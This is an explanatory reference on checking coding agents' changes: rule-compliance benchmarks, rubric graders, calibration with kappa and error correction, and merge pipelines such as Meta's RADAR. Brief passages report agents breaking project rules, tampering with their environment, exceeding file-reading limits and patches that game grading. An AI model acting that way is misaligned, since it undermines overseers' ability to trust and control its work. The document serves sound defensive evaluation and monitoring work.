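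### How often agents broke the rules

Dang and colleagues ran four models in two agent frameworks on 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agents also had to make a commit and write a pull request description. In one setting, they received a link to the project's guidelines and were told to read them. Their fixes passed the project's tests in about 83% of runs, but the agents broke 43.1% of the applicable rules that a checker could decide.

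In the other setting, the agents had a local file containing the extracted rules. Compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points on average, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed. Part of the reason is that agents with the local file opened it in 91.6% of runs, while agents given only the link tried to fetch the guidelines in 28.9% of runs and obtained text from them in 12.6%. Even with the rules in view, the best combination of model and framework still broke about 29% of them.

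In solved tasks, 50.3% of the violations were in the record of the agent's work and not in the final change. A merge gate that receives only the diff would miss them. However, the benchmark includes rules on disclosing AI assistance in this group, because a checker needs the record to know how the agent produced the work. So some of these violations are probably missing disclosures in the pull request, not mistakes the agent made while working.

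Rules on AI contributions, such as disclosure requirements, also have a large effect on the 43.1%. They account for only 37 of the 823 rules, but they apply to almost every task, and agents without the local file followed them less than a fifth of the time. The published counts imply that these rules produced nearly 40% of all violations in that setting. Excluding them, agents broke about a third of the rules. Eighteen of the benchmark's checkers, mostly in this group, require something from a human contributor, such as certifying that a person has understood the change, which an agent working alone can't honestly do.

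### What the faulty checkers do to the figure

Two software engineers independently examined 150 of the 823 checkers. After weighting for the size of each project, Dang and colleagues estimate that 87.2% of the checkers encode their rule correctly, which leaves about 105 faulty ones. The researchers did not correct or remove any after the audit.

Most of the faults were overly broad preconditions, which made the checker judge work that the rule doesn't cover. This can produce false violations, but also undeserved passes. If the faulty checkers produced 13% of the verdicts and all of those were false violations, removing them would lower the 43.1% to about 35%. This bound is rough because a checker with an overly broad precondition also gives more verdicts than it should.

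When the researchers counted only the exact checkers, agents without the local file still broke about 46% of the rules, so the approximate checkers don't explain the high rate. The finding that agents often break written rules therefore looks sound, but the percentage depends heavily on which rules a project has and how a checker implements them.

All 150 sampled checkers had passed their own test cases, including the ones the engineers rejected. The model that wrote each checker also wrote its test cases, so both could contain the same misreading of the rule. Someone still has to confirm that the model interpreted the rule correctly.

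An agent can also get a higher compliance rate by doing less. In one comparison, a submission with a one-line commit and no description triggered 6 rules and passed them all. A fuller submission, with a description and release notes, triggered 24 and passed 23. A team that tracks compliance should also track how many rules applied.

### From one correction to a check

Some rules first appear when a developer corrects an agent, for example by writing "You left debug files again". *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns such corrections into lasting rules. The system first decides whether the developer meant the instruction to last. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" applies to one task, so the system doesn't store it. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project.

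Each stored rule then has one of four outcomes:

- **Code check.** This is for simple rules without conditions or exceptions, such as a word limit. The current version supports only three types.
- **Model check.** A model judges the agent's work against a written specification.
- **Guidance only.** The agent receives the rule, but nothing checks it.
- **Inactive.** The rule is too ambiguous even to show to the agent.

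In one example, a developer says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." One file has a comment saying that the program retries once because an old proxy closes idle connections. An agent's change passes if it rewords the comment but keeps the reason, and fails if it keeps the retry but deletes the reason. The model checking the change needs both versions of the comment and should return "unknown" if the earlier one is missing.

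TellOnce activates a check only after it passes a separate review. The model that writes the check also writes three to nine test cases and labels each with the verdict the check should give. A second model call receives the rule, the check and the cases without those labels. It decides whether the check preserves the rule's meaning and labels the cases itself. If the two sets of labels agree, TellOnce runs the check on every case, and every result has to match the labels. A check that fails can go through up to three rounds of revision.

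Hiding the labels makes this a better test than SWE-CC's of whether a sentence was read correctly, because a second reader has to reach the same verdicts independently. But the experiments used the same model, GPT-6 Luna, for both roles, and it could misread a sentence the same way twice.

In a small test, most corrections did not become checks. TellOnce correctly declined to write checks for 19 of 31 clearly stated rules, because the evidence available while the agent works couldn't show whether they had been followed. It wrote 11 checks for the other 12 rules, and 8 of those checks passed all their cases. In a separate test on 48 pieces of work, the model checks missed one of the 24 violations and wrongly flagged two of the 24 pieces that had no violation.

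### How much the checks add

Zhou and colleagues let TellOnce learn from simulated users on one set of tasks, then tested it on new tasks without further corrections. On ClawArena, a benchmark of multi-step tasks whose files change during the task, they counted the answers that broke at least one of the user's preferences.

| Model | Best competing memory system | TellOnce's rules as text only | TellOnce with checks |
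|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |

The last two columns show that checking the rules and requesting revisions gained about 15 percentage points for each model. On a travel-planning benchmark, the same step gained only 0.7 to 2.7 points, because agents already followed most of the written rules. On both benchmarks, task scores stayed close to those of the best alternative.

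Neither benchmark focuses on coding. Zhou and colleagues used SWE-Together, a coding benchmark, to test whether earlier feedback improved later work. The quality score of the agent's first answer rose from 36.4 to 38.2 with Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 with Sol. These gains are small, and the experiment did not measure rule-breaking.

They also ran a test based on one real developer's history with coding agents, using 29 preference checks and six models. Agents satisfied 31.6% of the preferences with no rules, 54.0% with the relevant rules as text, and 70.1% with rules that included explicit checking criteria. Since the preferences are one person's, the order of the results is more informative than the percentages.

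### Rules found in old reviews

Reviewers also enforce rules that aren't in any guide. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, used models to collect such rules from pull request discussions. Their method compares the code before and after each suggestion to see whether the project adopted it, since a rejected suggestion shouldn't become a rule. The method produced 10,885 design rules. For their benchmark, SWE-Shield, people kept 1,787 that were relevant to particular issues.

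Many of these rules are hard to check with code. For example, Django developers discussing how to remove duplicate database results compared three solutions, including `distinct()`. It had passed the tests years earlier, but the project later withdrew it because it failed with one type of database. Django adopted a different solution. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro chose `distinct()` again and passed the benchmark's tests. Judging whether such a patch is acceptable requires knowing why the project rejected that solution, so SWE-Shield has three models judge each patch and uses the majority verdict. Those verdicts matched human judgements about 81% of the time, so some of the reported violations will be mistakes.

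*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes only review rules that a test can check. In one task, the agent has to make a program raise an error for unsupported data types, and the rule requires the error message to name the type. Each task comes with two example fixes. One passes the ordinary tests but breaks the rule, which shows that those tests don't already enforce it. The other passes the tests and follows the rule, which shows that an agent can do both.

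The 303 tasks cover 75 projects. Four models produced 644 fixes that passed the ordinary tests, but 221 of them (34%) broke the rule the model had been given. GPT-5.5 followed the rule in 70% of its working fixes when it was given the rule and 55% when it wasn't. The other models also followed it more often when given it, but for three of the four models, the share of bugs fixed fell by 3 to 10 percentage points. Each model made only one attempt per task in each condition, so the study can't show whether the extra requirement caused that drop. The number of fixes that passed both the ordinary tests and the rule check was 360 without the rule and 423 with it.

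### Rules that are too broad or out of date

A rule inferred from a few examples can easily be too broad. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RepoNorm, a system designed to prevent this. For each rule, RepoNorm records the required behaviour, the files the rule covers, the condition that activates it and any exception. It then searches the project for counterexamples.

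Jinja, a library for filling in web page templates, has functions that reduce a list to one value. When the list is empty, `first` and `random` return a special "undefined" value, while `sum` correctly returns zero and `join` correctly returns an empty string. RepoNorm might initially propose, based on `first` and `random`, that all such functions should return "undefined" for an empty list. A checker built on that rule would block correct code such as `sum` and `join`, so RepoNorm narrows the rule to functions that select an item from the list.

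RepoNorm can also search the project's Git history for evidence that developers kept, changed or retired a practice. Old commits alone can't establish or overturn a rule, because the code may have changed since then. If the history raises a doubt that can't be resolved by checking the current code, RepoNorm holds the rule for review.

The researchers gave the accepted rules to agents as guidance on 121 coding tasks. Compliance with requirements such as tests, changelogs and documentation rose from 34% to 49% for DeepSeek's model, from 32% to 43% for Qwen's and from 25% to 33% for Gemini. Compliance with rules about how the program behaves showed no clear change, and agents already followed most of those. The accepted rules were 86% accurate in a sample, but they fully covered only 35 of the 160 rules that mattered for the tasks. A looser selection covered 84 but was only 75% accurate. The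 stricter selection is better for a team that wants to block changes automatically, because a wrong rule stops good work, while a missing one leaves things as they were.

An accurate rule can become outdated. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count from 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. For 24 days, an `AGENTS.md` file in the repository for Codex's command-line tool contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. In an experiment, one agent rewrote working code to match an outdated file.

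Turning an outdated rule into a check makes the problem worse, because an agent can ignore a written rule but can't merge a change that fails the check. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) used a search for outdated rules that any team could copy. A script lists every file path in the instructions and flags those that once existed but no longer do. Two coding agents then confirm whether the text still presents the old path as current. This search misses outdated rules if the files they mention all still exist.

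*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* proposes telling agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to list the conflicts. This is sensible for old instructions, but it would undermine a new rule meant to change existing practice. The list is useful either way, because a person can decide whether to change the code or the rule in each case.

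### Testing a check on real changes

Three invented cases can expose a broken checker, but they are too few to estimate how often it will be wrong. To test the checkers used in RepoNorm's experiment, He and colleagues built 455 patches, of which 114 followed the rules and 341 each broke a particular rule. The checkers accepted all 114 compliant patches and caught 302 of the 341 violations. The 39 they missed all had misleading documentation, which the checkers couldn't detect because they tested only whether the documentation had changed. The researchers used these patches during development, so the checkers may do worse on new ones.

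A team can also test a new check on its own past changes, as it would test a reviewing model. If the check flags thirty of the last hundred merged changes and reviewers were happy with them, the rule may be outdated, the precondition may match too many changes, or the team may never have followed the rule. Merged changes may not contain any violations, so the team can also edit a few changes to break the rule and see whether the check catches them.

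Checks also need retesting when their rules change. TellOnce reuses a check only while its rule stays the same. A team can get much of the same protection by storing each rule's original wording beside its check and requiring a review of the check whenever someone edits the rule.

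## Rubric graders and how a team calibrates them

Coded rules can set requirements such as seven days of production backups, but they can't settle whether a change stays within its request, or whether a team could undo a database migration (a change to the structure of a live database) without losing data. SWE-CC left out rules that call for such judgement. A team can still check changes against such rules with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or a model applies one by one.

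### The parts of a rubric

Each criterion in a rubric covers one property, so that the grader can answer yes or no. The rubric names the evidence the grader must cite, such as an entry in Terraform's plan, so that a person can check the answer quickly. Weights show how much each criterion matters, and a threshold sets the score a change needs to pass. The grader can answer "unsure" when the evidence is missing or ambiguous. If that criterion could decide whether the change passes, a person reviews the change.

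Here is an invented rubric for configuration changes, applied to two changes that each cut the staging database's backups to one day. One edits the setting that staging shares with production, and the other gives staging its own setting.

| Criterion | Evidence to cite | Weight | Shared setting | Separate setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan alters only the environments named in the request | Request, plan entries | 3 | Yes or no: no | Yes |
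| The plan makes the requested alteration | Old and new values in the plan | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Reverting would restore everything, or the request accepts the loss | Request, database service's documentation | 2 | No | Unsure |
| The description names every running system affected | Description, plan entries | 1 | No | Yes |

The score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight, and a change needs 80% to pass. The shared edit scores 3 out of 9 (33%), so the grader blocks it. The separate setting scores 7 out of 9 (78%) if the unsure answer becomes a no and 100% if it becomes a yes, so a person has to decide. The developer asked for one day of backups but never said whether the service could delete the older ones it already holds.

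If the third criterion were only "the change is reversible", it would count against any cut in retention, including one the developer fully understood and wanted.

In this short rubric, failing either weight-3 criterion blocks a change. In a rubric with a total weight of 40, a change could fail one of them and still score 92.5%. A longer rubric therefore needs some criteria that block a change by themselves, like the critical problems in Griffiths's checklist.

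### Rubrics that an agent writes

A general rubric can't name the functions and files that matter for a particular bug, and writing a new one for every task takes time. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, gave the job to an agent. The method has three steps:

1. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the issue and explores the repository for up to 30 turns. Like the model that writes Google's fix specification, it sees neither the patch nor the official fix.
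2. It writes criteria under four headings: which files the patch should change, whether the patch does what the issue asks, whether it avoids cheating and unrelated edits, and how the program should behave when it runs. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3.
3. A second model, GPT-5, reads the issue, the patch and the rubric and marks each criterion 0 or 1. It doesn't run any code.

If *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i* and *sᵢ* is its mark, the patch's score is:

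score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *wₙsₙ*) / (*w*₁ + … + *wₙ*)

The researchers tested the scores on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two small open models each made 16 attempts at every task, and each method chose one attempt. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's tests.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The patch most similar to the other attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
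| A model's direct estimate that the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics closed somewhat more than half of the gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly. They were also cheaper than the other two methods that used an agent. A rubric cost about 25 cents and each grading cost 0.3 cents, while writing tests cost about 50 cents per task.

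When the agent had no access to the repository, the share of chosen patches that passed fell by 4.0 percentage points for the first model and 1.4 for the second. The criteria also became vaguer. One required a change to "the kbd role implementation file", where the agent with access had named the class and the file.

Some rubrics detected faults that the tests missed. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed while saving a figure with a small inset chart. A patch stopped the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero, and the tests passed. But Matplotlib then ignored the inset when it laid out the saved figure. The patch failed the rubric's criteria on keeping the inset's position and size.

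Other criteria were too narrow. A rubric for a Django task limited the changes to lines 1218–1230 of one file, which would count against a correct fix anywhere else. To see how common each problem was, the researchers had GPT-5 examine the criteria failed by patches that had passed the tests. It judged 54% of these failures to be useful objections and 46% to be of little use, for example because the criterion demanded one particular solution. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so these figures need a human check.

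### Choosing a threshold

To pick the best of 16 attempts, a grader only has to score good patches higher than bad ones on the same task. A merge gate usually receives one patch and has to compare its score with a fixed threshold, which is harder.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) adapted the method in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* and scored 7,291 patches by fifteen systems. On tasks with both passing and failing patches, a random passing patch outscored a random failing one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Passing patches averaged 0.84 and failing ones 0.51, but 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 7.8% of passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one.

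A quarter of the projects' own fixes scored below 0.74, so a threshold of 0.8 would block more than a quarter of them, even though the maintainers had merged them. Gerek and colleagues can't say how much of this comes from criteria that are too narrow, from wrong verdicts or from real shortcomings in the fixes.

A threshold also works less well for stronger agents. The gap in average score between passing and failing patches was 0.48 for the weakest agent and 0.06 for the strongest. Similarly, Li found that reviewers without a rubric accepted more failed patches when a stronger agent had written them.

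Several individual cases suggest ways to improve a gate:

- A patch to the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.94 even though it contained a badly indented line that stopped the library from loading. A syntax check would have caught it, so format checks should run before the rubric.
- Four patches to Django made the same effective one-line change and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24, because the grader gave different answers to the same criteria. Requiring cited evidence would make such errors easier to spot.
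- Another Django patch passed its tests but changed how the database grouped results when users had explicitly requested a sort order. The rubric had a criterion for this, and the patch failed it. However, most of the patch's very low score came from other criteria, some of which were too narrow or which the grader had applied wrongly.

Regrading a patch with the same rubric changed its score very little. Generating a new rubric for the same task changed scores by about 0.11 on average, enough to move many patches across a threshold. A team should therefore save the rubric for a task and use it for every revision of the patch, so that an agent doesn't pass on its second attempt only because the criteria changed.

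### Incomplete fixes and valid alternatives

A grader that is too lenient accepts fixes that solve only part of the problem, and one that is too strict rejects valid fixes that its author didn't expect. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) looked for both faults while building a security benchmark. In each of the benchmark's 250 tasks, an agent must find and repair vulnerabilities planted in a real repository. A program called a verifier passes a patch only if the patch blocks the researchers' attacks and leaves the software's existing functions working.

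Suppose a file server has several flaws that let an attacker read files outside the shared folder. A verifier that tests only one of them would accept a patch that leaves the others unfixed, and a verifier that requires a particular helper function would reject a correct patch that doesn't use it.

To find such faults, the researchers had panels of model judges inspect patches independently. Each judge could build the project and run the verifier. A judge accepted a patch only if the patch built and ran, closed the vulnerability, blocked variants of the attack, kept legitimate functions working, and didn't manipulate the grading. The researchers then reviewed the cases where the panel and the verifier disagreed.

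If a verifier had accepted an incomplete repair, they added another attack, and if it had rejected a valid one, they replaced the check on the code's structure with a check on its behaviour. When a judge was wrong, for instance because it flagged something that affected neither security nor function, the verifier's verdict stood. The final scores come from the verifiers alone. A team could use a model grader in the same way, to find mistakes in its coded checks without counting the model's verdict in each merge decision.

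Rubrics also need testing. In the backup example, a criterion requiring the agent to edit `staging.tf` would reject a correct override in another file, and one requiring the description to mention staging would accept the edit that also changes production. Before using a criterion, a team can try it on one incomplete fix and one valid alternative.

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation ...*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied how developers at Google edited rubrics written by a model. The model drafted rubrics for 50 bugs from the bug reports and the official fixes. Developers changed 44 of the rubrics, mostly by deleting material. They removed unnecessary requirements, such as a demand for minimal changes, from 31 rubrics and loosened 10 that followed the official fix too closely.

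A model then graded 115 patches, of which people considered 44 valid and 71 invalid. The published rates imply that it rejected 15 of the valid patches with the draft rubrics and only 3 with the edited ones. It accepted about 19 of the invalid patches with the drafts and 22 with the edited rubrics. Editing reduced false blocks but not misses, probably because the developers mostly deleted requirements and added something to only three rubrics.

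### Criteria that shift as people grade

A team calibrates a grader by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on past changes. This assumes that people know what they want before they start, which is often not the case.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build graders for a model that extracted names of people and organizations from tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers call "criteria drift". Some participants added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns.

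One participant gave some outputs a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. Several others went back and changed their grades, and one of them said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

The study was small and didn't involve code review, but the problem could easily arise there. An engineer might fail every change that touches two environments, then come across one where the developer clearly wanted to edit both. If the engineer relaxes the criterion without regrading the earlier changes, the labels contradict one another and no grader can match them all.

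If a team changes the human criteria and the grader together, better agreement may only mean that people have lowered their standards to suit the grader. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which grades coding agents' work on real requests, deals with this by changing them one at a time. Its researchers first refined the human criteria until annotators agreed better, then adjusted the grader to match that fixed reference. During the second stage, they also kept the weights fixed at 50% for accuracy, 35% for code quality and 15% for user experience.

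A team could proceed as follows:

1. Collect past changes, including plenty that later caused trouble.
2. Have two people grade some of them independently, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the criteria.
3. Fix the wording, then grade every change again from the beginning.
4. Adjust the grader's prompt and threshold on half of the changes, and measure its errors on the other half.

The team will revise the criteria again when agents start making new kinds of mistakes. It then has to repeat the grading, because error rates measured under the old wording may no longer apply.

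### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of a grader is the share of changes on which it agrees with a person. This can look impressive when most changes are good, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for that:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a change. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

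Suppose a person and a model grade the same 100 changes.

| | Model passes | Model blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 85 | 3 | 88 |
| Person blocks | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The model and the person agree on 94 of the 100 changes. By chance, both would pass 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of the changes and both would block 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%, so *P*ₑ is 78.9%. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.72. This is lower than the raw agreement of 0.94, which is a useful warning because the model passed 3 of the 12 changes that the person blocked.

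A given level of agreement means more when the two verdicts are about equally common, because less of it is expected by chance. In *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for the task of writing tools that scan code for bugs, a model judge agreed with people on 92.7% of 600 items. Chance agreement was 50.6%, so kappa was 0.85.

Kappa is hard to interpret when bad changes are very rare. A grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0, however high its agreement. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on whether agents had broken limits on reading files, but −0.01 on whether they had tampered with their environment, which they seldom did. A few disagreements over rare cases can produce a kappa near 0, so a team should also report the miss rate and the false-block rate, with the counts behind them.

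Those rates can reveal a grader that rarely rejects anything. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

Rejecting feedback whenever at least 4 of the 14 models objected worked better than a majority vote, but it still caught only 31% of the invalid feedback. Those models are now old, but *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for grammar rather than code. In one benchmark, models agreed with people on 94% to 95% of the items but caught only 9% to 20% of the faulty ones.

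People don't always agree with each other either. In a preliminary study by Shi and colleagues, three engineers wrote their own rubrics and judged the same 52 patches. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for three people, was only 0.31. When pairs of engineers used the same rubric, kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84. A shared rubric is therefore useful even before a team automates anything.

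A team can also judge the grader against how well people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ratings of code summaries, commit messages and code readability. On nearly half of the commit messages, the six raters' scores differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers compared each person with the median of the other raters, and each model with the median of all the raters. The best models from the original studies agreed less with the group than a typical person did. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

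A team can make a simpler version of this comparison by having two engineers grade the same changes. If the engineers' kappa with each other is 0.6 and the grader's kappa with each of them is 0.55, the grader agrees with them nearly as well as they agree with each other. Improving the criteria may then help more than improving the model.

### Correcting for a grader's known errors

Once a team knows how often its grader is wrong, it can estimate how many changes are really good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The formula treats good changes as the positive class, whereas earlier in this reference a positive result meant blocking a bad change. Here, sensitivity is the share of good changes that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad changes that it blocks.

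The grader passes most of the good changes and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

observed pass rate = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share of good changes gives:

true share = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader passes 80% of an agent's changes, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. The share of changes that should pass is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%.

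| | Passed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good changes | 691 | 36 | 727 |
| Bad changes | 109 | 164 | 273 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

About 14% of the changes that passed are bad. The formula can't show which ones, so a team can use it to monitor an agent or decide how much human review to keep, but not to decide whether to merge a particular change.

With these error rates, the raw pass rate overstates quality when fewer than 89% of the changes are good and understates it when more are. This grader should pass at least 40% of any set of changes, even if all of them are bad. If it passes only 35%, the formula gives a negative share of good changes. Unless the sample is small enough for chance to explain this, the measured error rates probably don't apply to those changes.

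The estimate is also imprecise. If the team measured the two rates on 100 good and 100 bad changes before grading the 1,000 new ones, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 82%. Grading more new changes would narrow the interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled changes.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows when the correction becomes unreliable. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which measures how well the grader distinguishes good changes from bad ones. This value is 0.55 in the example. For a grader that passes 96% of good changes and blocks 25% of bad ones, it is only 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate moves the estimate by almost five percentage points. Improving such a grader is more useful than correcting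 its results.

Error rates measured on one agent's work may also be wrong for another's. Fiedler had the model Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to biology exam questions. The denominator was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one comparison, applying a single set of error rates to both models made the less accurate one look better. Gerek and colleagues' results suggest that code graders have a similar problem, since the graders' scores separated good patches from bad ones much less clearly for stronger agents. A team that switches to a new coding agent should label a fresh sample of its changes before comparing its corrected pass rate with the old agent's.

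## Combining the checks into a merge decision

Every check described so far lets some bad changes through and stops some good ones. Teams therefore run several checks on each change and use the results to decide whether it can merge and how many people must read it first.

### Cheap checks first

The checks usually run in order of increasing effort, starting with the build, the tests and the policy rules. A risk score then estimates how likely the change is to cause trouble, a reviewing model reads the changes that look safe, and a person reads whatever remains.

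This example uses an invented week with 1,000 changes. It assumes ten cents for a model review, which is roughly what Opus 5.5 cost at medium effort in Shen and colleagues' study, and $25 for about fifteen minutes of an engineer's time.

| Step | Changes that reach it | Cost each | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks | 1,000 | 1¢ | $10 | 200 fail and go back to the agent |
| Risk score | 800 | 0.1¢ | $1 | 300 go straight to a person |
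| Model review | 500 | 10¢ | $50 | 350 merge, 150 go to a person |
| Person | 450 | $25 | $11,250 | |

Checking the week's changes costs about $11,300, nearly all of it for people's time. If engineers read every change before the fixed checks ran, $5,000 of their time would go to the 200 changes that fail their tests. Having the model read those 200 would waste only $20. The team should therefore have people review last, but the order of the automated checks hardly affects the total cost. For another $30, the model could also review the 300 risky changes, so that the person reading each one starts with a list of possible faults.

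The order of the checks affects only cost and delay when a change has to pass all of them, but it also affects safety when an early check lets a change skip a later one, as happens to the 350 changes that merge unread. Suppose 25 of the 500 changes that look safe are bad. A reviewer that misses 47% of bad changes, as Opus did in that study, would let about 12 of them merge without a person seeing them. The risk score has to ensure that those 12 can't do much damage.

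### Meta's RADAR

The largest published example of this arrangement is RADAR, which Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, a paper from May 2026. Meta built it because the amount of code in each change that a developer merged had roughly doubled in a year, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling. RADAR puts a change written by software through five stages:

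1. It checks where the change came from and whether that source is eligible.
2. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by Sarbanes-Oxley (a US law on financial reporting) and anything that needs an additional review.
3. A machine-learning model, the Diff Risk Score, ranks the change by how likely it is to cause harm, mainly a production incident.
4. A reviewing model reads the code. It has to report confidence of at least 8 out of 10, place every edit in a safe category and find no risk signal.
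5. The change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. If nobody does, it merges.

A change that fails one of the first four stages goes to a person. The safe categories include removing unused code, adding tests or log messages, and restructuring code without altering its behaviour. The risk signals include bugs, security flaws and large structural changes. The imaginary company's backup edit alters how a running database behaves, so it fits none of the safe categories and should go to a person if the model classifies it correctly.

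The conditions depend on the source.

| Source of the change | Condition on the source | Changes that can qualify by risk score | Model review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that makes a fully specified edit | People have approved the program | All | No |
| A program that uses a model to write the edits | People have approved its configuration | Usually the safest 20% | Yes |
| An agent following a saved prompt, or "runbook" | A clean record over the past 60 days | The safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Yes |
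| A developer | An eligible role and a team on call for problems | The safest 5% by default | Yes |

A runbook has a clean record if it has had no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore be treated differently if Meta has reverted earlier work by one of them. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes.

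A developer's change that passes can merge at once, and a person reviews it afterwards unless it also meets stricter criteria. Organizations within Meta can set their own limits. One has effectively switched off the risk score for changes written by software and relies on the reviewing model instead.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and the reviewed changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

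### What RADAR's ratios measure

RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so its ratios do not show that its review is better than a person's. The risk score alone could produce a large gap in incident rates. Adams and colleagues illustrate the score's accuracy with a cutoff that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the others, even if the same people reviewed both groups with the same care. RADAR's cutoffs are stricter, and its other rules exclude more risky changes.

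The published ratios also divide reverts and incidents by all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it didn't merge. Some of those may have merged after a person reviewed them, but abandoned changes can't cause incidents. At the extreme, if none of them had merged, the revert rate per merged change would be just over half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate would be about one thirty-first.

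A footnote offers more direct evidence. Experts examined all the incidents and, if we read it correctly, judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. But the company that runs the system made this judgment in hindsight. A trial that sent a random half of the eligible changes to people would be more convincing, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the changes were not randomly assigned.

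Meta also relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the paper concludes that this did not reduce safety. But the paper's ratios combine changes from before and after the relaxation, so they can't support that conclusion.

According to the paper, RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a duration can't fall by more than 100%. If the figure means that changes reviewed by people took 3.3 times as long, the reduction was about 70%, and if it means they took 330% longer, the reduction was about 77%. The reported 35% fall in median review time doesn't have this problem.

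InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the machine-learning library PyTorch now uses an open-source system, modelled on RADAR, that lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's maintainers.

### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Meta's system looks for changes that don't need human review. The Claude Code team at Anthropic instead has a model review every change, then decides how many people should review it too. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) sets a goal that most pull requests should merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. The team tracks how many human approvals each change gets and how long the change waits for them. If reverts or incidents rise, the team concludes that it has only moved work from reviewing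 changes to fixing them.

Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Before opening a pull request, it runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh conversation. Several layers follow:

- Automated jobs run the tests again on different platforms, and a failure blocks the merge.
- Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents, called verifiers, vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving findings by severity.
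- A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
- A classifier reads the change and decides whether zero, one or two people have to approve it. Some paths always need a person.
- A merge queue reruns the checks on the latest code.
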